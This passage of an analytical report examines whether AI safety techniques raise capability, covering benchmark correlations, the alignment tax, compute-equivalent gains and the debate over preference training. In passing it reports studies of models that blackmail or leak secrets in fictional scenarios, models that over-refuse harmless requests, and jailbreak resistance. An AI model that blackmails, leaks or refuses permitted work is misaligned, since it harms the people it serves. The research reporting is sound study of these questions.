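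Successful safety research could raise the correlation. The researchers' ideal is a training technique that makes safety improve along with capability, so that each new model is safer without extra effort. If every developer adopted such a technique for honesty, honesty scores would start to correlate with capability. Anyone who applied the 40% rule would then class the honesty test as a disguised capability test, even though the models had become more honest.

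Rank correlation also ignores how much scores differ. If 26 models score between 80 and 81 on a safety test, in order of capability, ρ is 1. Yet the strongest model would score at most one point higher than the weakest, too little for a company to advertise. Another reader of the post raised this problem, and one of the researchers agreed that such a test would usually be less open to safetywashing.

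### Few models, and related ones

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty of a correlation is to convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With 26 models and a correlation of 0.40, z is 0.42 with a 95% margin of 0.41, which converts back to a correlation between about 0.01 and 0.68. The interval for a rank correlation is slightly wider. A safety test whose measured correlation is exactly at the researchers' borderline might therefore be almost uncorrelated with capability, or as strongly correlated with it as capability tests are with each other.

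The stronger correlations are more reliable. The interval for TruthfulQA runs from about 0.62 to 0.91. The weakest jailbreak correlation, −0.28, has an interval from −0.60 to 0.12, so its sign is uncertain.

The models are not independent, although these calculations assume they are. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B, for instance, come from the same developer and generation. If the 26 models carried only as much information as eight unrelated ones, the interval around 0.40 would extend from −0.42 to 0.86.

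Wang and colleagues show that a small group of models can give a misleading correlation. They compared two safety scores for AI agents: how often a model recognises a record of harmless behaviour as harmless, and how little of a harmful task it completes when asked. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the 18-model correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models they left out.

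Testing the same models repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages, which gave 100 pairs of scores. General knowledge had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks, so models seemed safer where they knew more. After the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. When a model was unusually knowledgeable in one language, attacks on it in that language were no less likely to succeed. The 100 pairs therefore contained much less evidence for a link than their number suggests. More capable models may still be safer overall, because subtracting the averages also removes the differences between strong and weak models.

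### Hazardous knowledge

The three largest negative correlations in the table come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A model that gets more questions right receives a lower safety score. The questions cover difficult science and computing, so more capable models get more of them right. Reversing the score therefore turns a strong positive correlation with capability into a strong negative one.

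The correlation is therefore negative because of the scoring rule, and the researchers themselves call it obvious. They conclude that the test isn't prone to safetywashing, which is correct in one sense, because nobody can raise the safety score merely by building a more capable model. But the −87.5% correlation isn't evidence that safety and capability are separate, because without the reversed scoring, the biosecurity questions correlate with capability more closely than ETHICS or TruthfulQA do.

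The sign may not be permanent either. One reader of the post predicted that it would flip if developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their strongest models. Refusals can lower the score in the same way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 of the WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 666. They counted each refusal as wrong, so the model could have scored at most 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The score therefore barely distinguishes a suppressed capability from a removed one, which matters to a state whose rival might obtain the model and train the refusals away.

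### Do the 2024 figures still hold?

The broad pattern holds among newer models, but some individual figures probably don't. No one has repeated the calculation with the same tests on newer models, so the evidence comes from studies with related methods.

Desai and colleagues come closest. They tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones, and four on which the ranking seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. They then grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each was meant to measure.

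Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to tests of other safety concepts. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, a group that includes both WMDP and sycophancy, the relationship with capability was strongly negative, as in 2024. But correlations with capability tests were on average only 0.04 stronger than those with tests of other safety concepts, which means that many of these tests have nearly as much in common with other safety tests. The difference was 0.04 among models released before October 2024 and 0.06 among later ones, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to older models.

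Desai and colleagues also examined individual answers, a more direct way to look for the jangle fallacy. If two tests measure the same thing, a statistical model that assigns each AI model one level of ability should predict its answers about as well as one that assigns it a separate level for each test. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When they paired ethics tests with capability tests, using two levels improved the score by only 0.012, the same as for pairs of capability tests. The improvement was 0.062 when they paired refusal of harmful requests with over-refusal (refusal of harmless ones). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so an unhelpful model could get a high safety score if the score were based on refusals alone.

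Some apparent shared ability may come from the format of the tests. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. For example, a multiple-choice version of one refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with free-answer refusal tests. Format could also explain part of the 2024 results, because ETHICS, TruthfulQA and most of the capability tests have fixed answers, while the jailbreak tests don't. It can't explain all of them, since MT-Bench uses free answers and still has a correlation of 78.7%.

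BBQ scores remain hard to interpret. One of the benchmark's ambiguous questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. *Safetywashing* found only a weak negative correlation with general capability for the ambiguous questions. The findings may differ because BBQ produces both an accuracy score and a bias score. Developers often publish the accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

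The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks may have changed more. Wang and colleagues measured capability by combining two exam-style tests, MMLU and GPQA. The correlation was +0.08 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 in an expanded group of 41 models, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.60. Both figures are higher than the −0.28 to −0.43 in *Safetywashing*. They aren't strictly comparable, because the attacks and capability scores were different, and the change between Wang and colleagues' two groups could be chance. But a rise would be consistent with developers putting more safety work into their strongest models.

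The same study measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation with capability was −0.44 among the first 21 models, −0.16 among all 40, and +0.07 among the 19 new models alone. Here too the change could be chance, but the evidence that smarter models blackmail more is now much weaker than it was in 2025.

The developer seems to matter more than capability for these dispositions. Among models from the same developer, the correlations averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, and their signs varied by developer. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers still accounted for roughly 34% and 57% of the variation in safety ranks. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's LMArena rating and its safety as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro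 had one of the highest ratings but was among the least safe models, while Claude Sonnet 4, also rated very highly, was much safer. If two equally capable models can differ this much in safety, their developers must have done something different in training, which a state might be able to share.

These correlations can't show how such a technique would affect a rival's capability, but they can help a government judge a developer's evidence for the technique. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scores 70 on TruthfulQA, up from 60 for its predecessor, and credits a new honesty technique. If the new model is also larger, it would probably have scored higher even without the technique. The government should ask for safety and capability scores from the same model trained with and without the technique.

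## Measuring what a safety technique does to capability

Evaluators can test how a safety technique affects capability by training the same model with and without it. They measure the model's safety and capability, apply the technique to a copy, and repeat the measurements on the copy. The original and the copy start out identical, so any difference between them comes from the technique, chance, or something else the evaluators changed.

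Evaluators can easily change something besides the safety technique by accident. Most safety techniques involve extra training, and extra training on almost any text can shift a model's scores. Ideally, the control copy would get the same amount of training on ordinary text, much as a drug trial gives its control group a placebo. The evaluators would also use the same prompts for both copies and repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same procedure rarely give identical results. Most of the experiments below, however, only compare the trained model with the untrained one.

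### The alignment tax and its negative

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. A model that drops from 60 to 55 has paid a tax of 5. If it rises to 63 instead, the tax is −3, and those 3 points are capability spillover. Bai and colleagues call such gains "alignment bonuses".

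Some definitions can't register a gain. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for reasoning ability, but counts the tax as zero whenever the score holds steady or improves. That suits a developer who only worries about damage. But suppose a technique changes the scores of five models by +6, +4, 0, −2 and −3. The average score rises by 1 point, yet the average tax is also 1 point, so a state reading only the tax would think the technique made models slightly worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the "safety tax" as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out spillover before anyone has run an experiment. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the size of the loss depends on how researchers train and test the model, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together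 instead of assuming a loss.

The word "tax" can also cover drawbacks unrelated to capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's original training data to make the model better aligned, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. But it also counts implementation complexity as part of the tax, because developers are less likely to adopt a technique that disrupts their existing methods.

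### InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistants

Ouyang and colleagues scored their models after each stage of training, so their results show the effect of each stage. They started with GPT-3 in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and hired 40 contractors. They first trained the models to imitate demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Next came preference training, which used the contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. For a final version, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the preference training.

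These are the scores of the largest model on five ordinary language tests, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | Original GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After preference training | Preference training with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
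| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Larger size evidently did not prevent the alignment tax. After preference training, the largest model scored lower on reading comprehension than the original 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 58.9. The largest model's RTE score rose, so the same technique reduced performance on one task and improved it on another.

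Mixing in the original text removed the loss on SQuADv2 and most of the loss on the next two tests, and it turned the loss on HellaSwag into a gain. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, penalising the model for departing from its earlier outputs, but it didn't repair the losses even when they raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength on their smallest model.

Bai and colleagues found that the effect of alignment training depended on model size. It raised the average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense for their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, but lowered it for their small models. When the prompt included worked examples, the larger models did about as well as they had without the training.

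They also mention an alternative explanation. Their crowdworkers had mostly been talking to models with 52 billion parameters, so the training data resembled what the largest models would already have written. Small models may have lost more because the data was unfamiliar to them, not just because they were small. This was a footnote in 2022, but later work on reasoning models has made it look more important.

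### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training such a model for reasoning and then for safety. They trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning written by a different model.

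| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. The SafeChain paper had reported gains on some reasoning tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce them.

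A safety technique can reduce capability without making a model safer. On a third model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 8 points, and the rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on the same questions. SafeChain's reasoning came from another DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues conjectured that familiar data does less damage.

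*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this conjecture by rewriting the safety examples to resemble the target model's own output before training on them. For DirectRefusal, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with training on the original examples, while maintaining safety. Models also tended to lose more reasoning ability when the data was further from their usual output. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses no outside examples. It steers a model towards refusing harmful requests, then trains the model on the reasoning it produces. The paper cautions, however, that distance from the model's usual output doesn't determine performance by itself.

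Safety training can also improve reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that training models to imitate safety examples made their reasoning worse, while reinforcement learning for safety consistently improved both safety and reasoning. The largest models in the study had 8 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger ones. If they do, researchers trying to stop safety training from reducing capability may end up producing spillover, and a state could no longer assume that adopting a safety technique would make a rival's models less capable.

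### A check that looks only for losses

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent the safety techniques. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 1,601 methods for fixing ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about half an hour of training on one processor. The best ones reduced all ten failures and also worked on larger models.

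The researchers measured side effects by giving every trained model 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems, and 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as a word limit. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of the three scores fell entirely below the original model's interval.

Anthropic's summary of the work says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". But the paper's appendix reports that, with the best methods, MMLU scores were level or higher for eight of the ten failures, while IFEval scores fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All of these methods passed the capability check because it catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

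If the methods had no real effect on instruction-following and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be 1 in 1,024. The results aren't independent, because they share five starting models and the same 200 prompts. But even if we count each starting model only once, the chance is 1 in 32. So at least some of the methods probably made the models worse at following instructions.

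A more sensitive check would compare the answers to each prompt before and after training. Suppose 20 of the 200 answers change from right to wrong and 4 change from wrong to right. The score falls by 8 percentage points, which would pass the researchers' check. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 650 trials.

The check also flags only drops in capability, so a method that raised a model's mathematics score by 15 points would pass. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid damaging a model, but a state deciding what to share would want the evaluators to flag large gains as well.

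### Converting a gain into computing power

Three points on a mathematics test and three points on a translation test are not the same amount of capability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert gains into a common unit, the computing power that developers would otherwise have needed to get the same improvement. They calculate this compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

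1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computing power C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same C, plus the technique.
3. Estimate the computing power C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means a rival using the technique could match, on that test, a model trained without it on five times as much computing power. A result of 1 means no change, and a result below 1 means the technique lowers performance.

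One example is process supervision, in which people check each step of a solution and not just the final answer. This is useful for safety because it discourages bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. It also raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 points. In the same study, a model trained with 200 times as much computing power scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computing power, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

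Davidson and colleagues measure InstructGPT's improvement by the contractors' preferences. Training on demonstrations improved the model's rating by more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and preference training then added a gain worth more than a further 130-fold increase. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so computing power was proportional to size, and the combined gain is equivalent to using more than 30 × 130 = 3,900 times as much computing power. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the training used about 0.3% of the computing power that went into GPT-3. Figures from Ouyang and colleagues imply nearer 1.8%, which is still a very small share.

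Davidson and colleagues call the 3,900 figure overly optimistic because it measures exactly what the training was meant to maximise. They put the gain above 130 on three public tests, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, but found no gain on many others. The same method can also cause large losses. After preference training without the original training text mixed in, the largest GPT-3 scored lower on SQuADv2 than the smallest, which had taken about 1/130 as much computing power to train. The compute-equivalent gain from preference training on that test was therefore less than 1/130.

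Some of these large numbers result more from the test than from the technique. On a test of summarising news articles, the original GPT-3 scored 0.182 at the smallest size and 0.196 at the largest, so more than 100 times the computing power improved the score by only 0.014. The preference-trained small model scored 0.218. This modest improvement looks huge when converted into computing power because extra computing power barely raises scores on this test. Davidson and colleagues warn about this problem. Reports of a compute-equivalent gain should always name the test and give the change in the original score.

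### Drawing out an ability the model already had

The contractors judged that a well-chosen prompt improved GPT-3's answers more than a 130-fold increase in size did. A prompt doesn't change the network, so GPT-3 must already have had the ability to give those better answers. Davidson and colleagues count the improvement as a gain because they want to know how well a system can perform, but someone measuring what a technique teaches a model would leave it out.

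The estimated effect of preference training depends heavily on whether the baseline model gets a good prompt. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a good prompt 71% of the time. On the scale that reward models use, where a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, those are leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points, so a good prompt closes about half the gap.

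Bai and colleagues gave preference training to models that had already learned to write Python, using ordinary conversations with almost no code. The larger models then did modestly better on a programming test, presumably because they had become better at following instructions in general. But the original model did slightly better than the preference-trained one when its prompt included a couple of examples of good code, so prompting alone closed the whole gap.

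Bai and colleagues also gave each model up to 100 attempts at a problem and counted a success if any attempt worked. If training only makes a model choose its good answers more often, the untrained model should catch up as attempts increase. It didn't catch up, but inferring that the training taught a new skill is risky, because the result with prompts shows that a model can have an ability it seldom displays even in 100 attempts.

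Some researchers suspect that training after the initial stage generally changes how a model responds more than what it knows. *EvalSafetyGap* finds evidence compatible with this in particular models, but not enough to conclude that such training affects only style. The fair comparison is with a well-prompted control model if a rival's engineers write good prompts, or with a control model without special prompting if the rival's users just type in questions.

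### Refusals scored as wrong answers

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. After safety training, it refuses 10 of them and answers the other 90 as it would have before. If it would have answered 8 of the refused questions correctly, it now gets 72 right. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures will report a capability loss of 8 percentage points, while one who excludes them will report accuracy of 72/90, or 80%, and no loss.

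Leaving refusals out can also create an apparent gain. If the model refuses 10 questions that it would have got wrong, it still gets 80 right, but its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises to 89%. Its knowledge of chemistry is the same in all of these cases.

The same answers can show a large improvement or a slight decline, depending on the measure. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain of an answer. Preference training raised the 6-billion-parameter model's share of true answers from 41% to 93%, because declining to comment counts as true. But the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 21% to 19%.

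Refusals may also explain part of the safety tax on reasoning models. Huang and colleagues report only the share of correct answers. A model that had learned from DirectRefusal to refuse mathematics problems, or to stop reasoning after a sentence or two, would get the same low score as one that had lost its mathematical ability. The DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight processors, so it is at least plausible that the model kept much of that ability. Evaluators can distinguish refusals from errors by publishing separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

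### The technique as used and as usable

All of these measurements describe a particular trained model, but researchers who publish a technique usually publish a procedure that others can apply to different data.

The same training algorithm can be used for both capability and safety. Huang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning twice in making its R1 model, first to draw out reasoning ability and then to make the model more helpful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO to train InstructGPT on human preferences, and *ThinkSafe* credits PPO, among other methods, with strengthening reasoning in mathematics and programming. Imitation training can either raise or lower reasoning ability, depending on the examples. Training on worked solutions raised the average reasoning score of Huang and colleagues' main model from 40.8% to 63.4%, and training on refusals then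 lowered it to 32.5%.

PPO and imitation training are general methods that safety researchers borrowed, so their uses elsewhere aren't spillover from safety research. The problem arises when the safety researchers have invented something. Suppose a laboratory develops a new kind of preference training and uses it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model scores 50 on a programming test both before and after. A rival then reads the paper and applies the method to judgements about which of two programs is better. The table gives the programming score of a model that starts at 50:

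| Training data | Rival's existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements about refusals | 50 | 50 |
| Judgements about programs | 58 | 66 |

The laboratory's model scores 50 both before and after the training, so the laboratory finds no spillover, which is correct for the model it trained. But the rival reaches 66 with the published method and could have reached 58 without it, so the method's spillover is 8 points. Testing the technique only on refusal data would never reveal this. People dispute whether the best-known form of preference training sped up AI in this way, and the answer depends on what developers would have done without it.

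Bai and colleagues recommend this sort of reuse. They trained a preference model on a mix of data on helpfulness, harmlessness and the quality of summaries, and found that the large versions judged each as well as specialised models did. They see no reason not to combine alignment training with training for valuable skills. This is useful to a company building a product, but it also means that anyone who receives the method can use it to train those skills.

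The system that Chen and colleagues built is perhaps an even better example. The models it produced became safer and probably a little worse at following instructions, so a before-and-after test of those models shows a tax. But the system is a team of AI agents that read the literature, propose training methods, test them, and keep whatever raises a set of scores. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks with programming benchmarks, the same system would search for ways to make models better at programming. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show how well it would work or how much it would add to the tools that rivals already have.

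An evaluator can estimate the spillover of a technique as usable by filling in a table like the one above for a few skills that a rival would clearly want, such as programming, mathematics and planning. The largest gain found this way is a lower limit, because the rival may think of data that the evaluator didn't try. The spillover also depends on what the state hands over. If the state gives the rival only the judgements about refusals, the rival's programming score stays at 50 under either method, but sharing the training method as well would make the extra 8 points available.

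## Differential progress and the choice of baseline

To find out whether safety research sped up AI, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the research. A rival that gains 8 points from a published training method benefits only until it would have found something as good by itself. Comparing two copies of a model, one trained with the method and one without, can't show when that would have been.

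### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, at least while there are many independent powers and the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, he thought governments should promote vaccines and delay biological weapons. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them.

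In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for innovation policy, which Sandberg quotes in *Differential Technology Development*: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." A technology can reduce another's risks by replacing it, defending against it, or modifying it, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, a later, peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) say that the principle is useful only if people can anticipate a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and conclude that both are sometimes possible.

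Sandberg also discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If this is true, any important capability that safety research produces would have arrived eventually without it. Getting it earlier can still matter a great deal. Sandberg points out that nothing obvious prevented people from inventing vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and that doing so would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

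It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which protects cities but may make its owner more willing to strike first. He also notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence as a technology worth speeding up, because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree. However, *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking* describes a simple model in which faster progress in AI could easily reduce the total risk of extreme catastrophes. The result depended heavily on quantities that are very hard to estimate, and other plausible values would have reversed it.

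Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators regularly reconsider whether a line of work still counts as differential development. This is especially important for AI safety, where the same training method may be both the protective technology and the dangerous one.

### Spillover at a given date

Let C₁(t) be the level of capability at date t with the research, and C₀(t) the level there would have been without it. The counterfactual spillover is

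spillover(t) = C₁(t) − C₀(t).

In a hypothetical example, the world's best model scores 50 on a capability test, and ordinary progress adds 1 point a month. Safety researchers then publish a technique that adds 10 points at once. The table compares the best score with their research to what it would have been without it, under two assumptions about who else would have found the technique.

| Months after publication | With the research | Without it, if nobody else finds the technique for 24 months | Without it, if a product team finds it after 2 months |
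|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 63 | 53 | 63 |
| 12 | 72 | 62 | 72 |
| 23 | 83 | 73 | 83 |
| 24 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

Suppose a safety technique raises a model's capability score by 10 points. After a year, the spillover is 10 points if nobody else would have found the technique for two years, but zero if a product team would have found it in two months. A before-and-after test would show 10 points in both cases.

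The alternative needn't be the same technique. If engineers already had another method worth 8 points, the spillover would never exceed 2.

The same comparison is necessary for safety. Suppose models become dangerous when they score 70, and safety researchers gain one unit of knowledge a month from their other work. If nobody else would have found the technique for two years, models would have reached 70 in month 20 without it, and the researchers would have had 20 units by then. With the technique, models reach 70 in month 10. Even if the technique is itself worth 6 units of safety knowledge, the researchers have only 16 by then, so the world is less prepared for dangerous models even though the technique made every model safer.

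If a product team would have found the technique two months later, models would have reached 70 in month 10 and the researchers would have had 16 units either way. Neither the spillover nor the safety benefit would have lasted, unless the safety researchers used their lead to start on something else.

The table also assumes that the technique doesn't change the rate of later progress, but it might if it attracts investors. If capability grows by 1.2 points a month once the technique exists, instead of 1, then a discovery made 24 months early leaves capability permanently 4.8 points higher than it would otherwise have been, or four months ahead at the new rate. A discovery made two months early leaves it 0.4 points higher, or about ten days ahead. Much of the dispute over preference training concerns this effect.

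### Did preference training speed up AI?

Paul Christiano worked on preference training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post written soon after ChatGPT's release. He "wildly" guesses that his work there, including some early training of language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

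He gives several reasons for such a low figure. The next-best technique, imitating good examples, works nearly as well as preference training. As models improved, it also became increasingly certain that somebody would train them on human preferences. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so he expects their accidental contribution to be a small part of total progress. Finally, he thinks that avoiding preference training would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. He believes this would have cancelled most of the benefit of any delay.

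One critic replied in the comments that the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 was preference training. On this view, preference training removed an obstacle to selling AI, and ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft whose effect was comparable to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. In his view, it succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. People would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

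Christiano and the critic resolved part of their disagreement by comparing definitions. The critic was counting $200–500 billion of AI investment in 2023, much of it inside large technology companies, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He estimated that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and that the race might have made a huge difference. The critic also credited preference training with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies at least four to eight weeks.

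Both sets of numbers are guesses. The two people mainly disagree about what would have replaced preference training, and how soon.

There is some evidence about the replacement. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One user who had tried the older model found ChatGPT much better at dialogue. OpenAI may have changed the training data between the two models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

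The choice of baseline also depends on what counts as RLHF. Some people use the term only for reinforcement learning against a reward model, while others include imitation of highly rated outputs, since the ratings are also human feedback. Under the broader definition, text-davinci-002 was a product of RLHF, so comparing it with its successor doesn't show what would have happened without human feedback.

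The critic's best example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so erratically that the critic considered it commercially unviable. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next-best alternative to preference training, which would mean that preference training was hard to replace. But another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while other models trained without reinforcement learning did not.

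It is also unclear who else would have developed preference training. Christiano believes John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed it or something equally good. The critic thought this was weak evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if persuaded that the work sped up commercialisation. Anthropic had its own preference training, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The critic wanted an example of a team that had adopted the method without any connection to Christiano's team.

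Another commenter argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work must have been neutral for safety too. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that most work in science and engineering has an effect mainly in this way. Starting preference training earlier lets researchers begin sooner on the harder problems it leaves unsolved.

He says this benefit was smaller than he had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods, such as having AI systems debate each other for a human judge, to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He considers this the best argument against the work's impact, since safety researchers could have left preference training to others and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale.

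### What a lost month costs

Some researchers defend work with spillover by saying it produces two units of safety progress for each unit of capability progress. The alignment researcher Nate Soares rejects this defence, because some safety research can't be sped up by adding people.

He illustrates the problem with a toy model in which making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years no matter how many researchers join, because every step depends on the one before.

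If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the work. A technique that completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, and none of the four long projects finishes. If AGI is 30 years away, the same technique leaves 28 years, which is enough to finish everything. Losing a month therefore does great harm when there is no time to spare and none otherwise.

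Soares thinks that theoretical work on how minds pursue goals must mostly be done in sequence, because researchers may have to replace their basic concepts several times. Observing how existing models behave is easier to divide among many people. If he is right, preference training sped up observational work, the part of safety research that least needed to go faster.

Christiano's view of safety research is almost the reverse. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. On this view, a month lost in 2018 would matter much less than a month lost shortly before AGI, because few people were doing useful safety work in 2018.

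Capability research might also be partly sequential. In a discussion of Soares's argument, one reader suggested that safety researchers who contribute only to the parallel part of capability research may hardly bring AGI forward at all. Soares expects mainstream work to have little counterfactual impact, since someone else will often have the same idea a few months or years later. Unusual research is less likely to speed up AI, but may speed it up by more when it does. A 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by two years and a 50% chance of bringing it forward by two weeks both amount to an expected speedup of about a week.

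### Spillover through deployment

Some safety methods don't make a model more capable, but do make people willing to use it. Suppose a bank has a model that handles complaints well but reveals another customer's details in one conversation out of 200, so the bank doesn't use it. A safety team then cuts the rate to one in a million, and the bank starts using the model to handle thousands of complaints a day. The model's coding and planning scores haven't changed, so a before-and-after test shows no spillover. But the developer now has revenue to spend on training the next model.

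Christiano's critic believes preference training worked partly in this way. In the critic's view, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that developers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, while Christiano thinks it was that the underlying models were much weaker.

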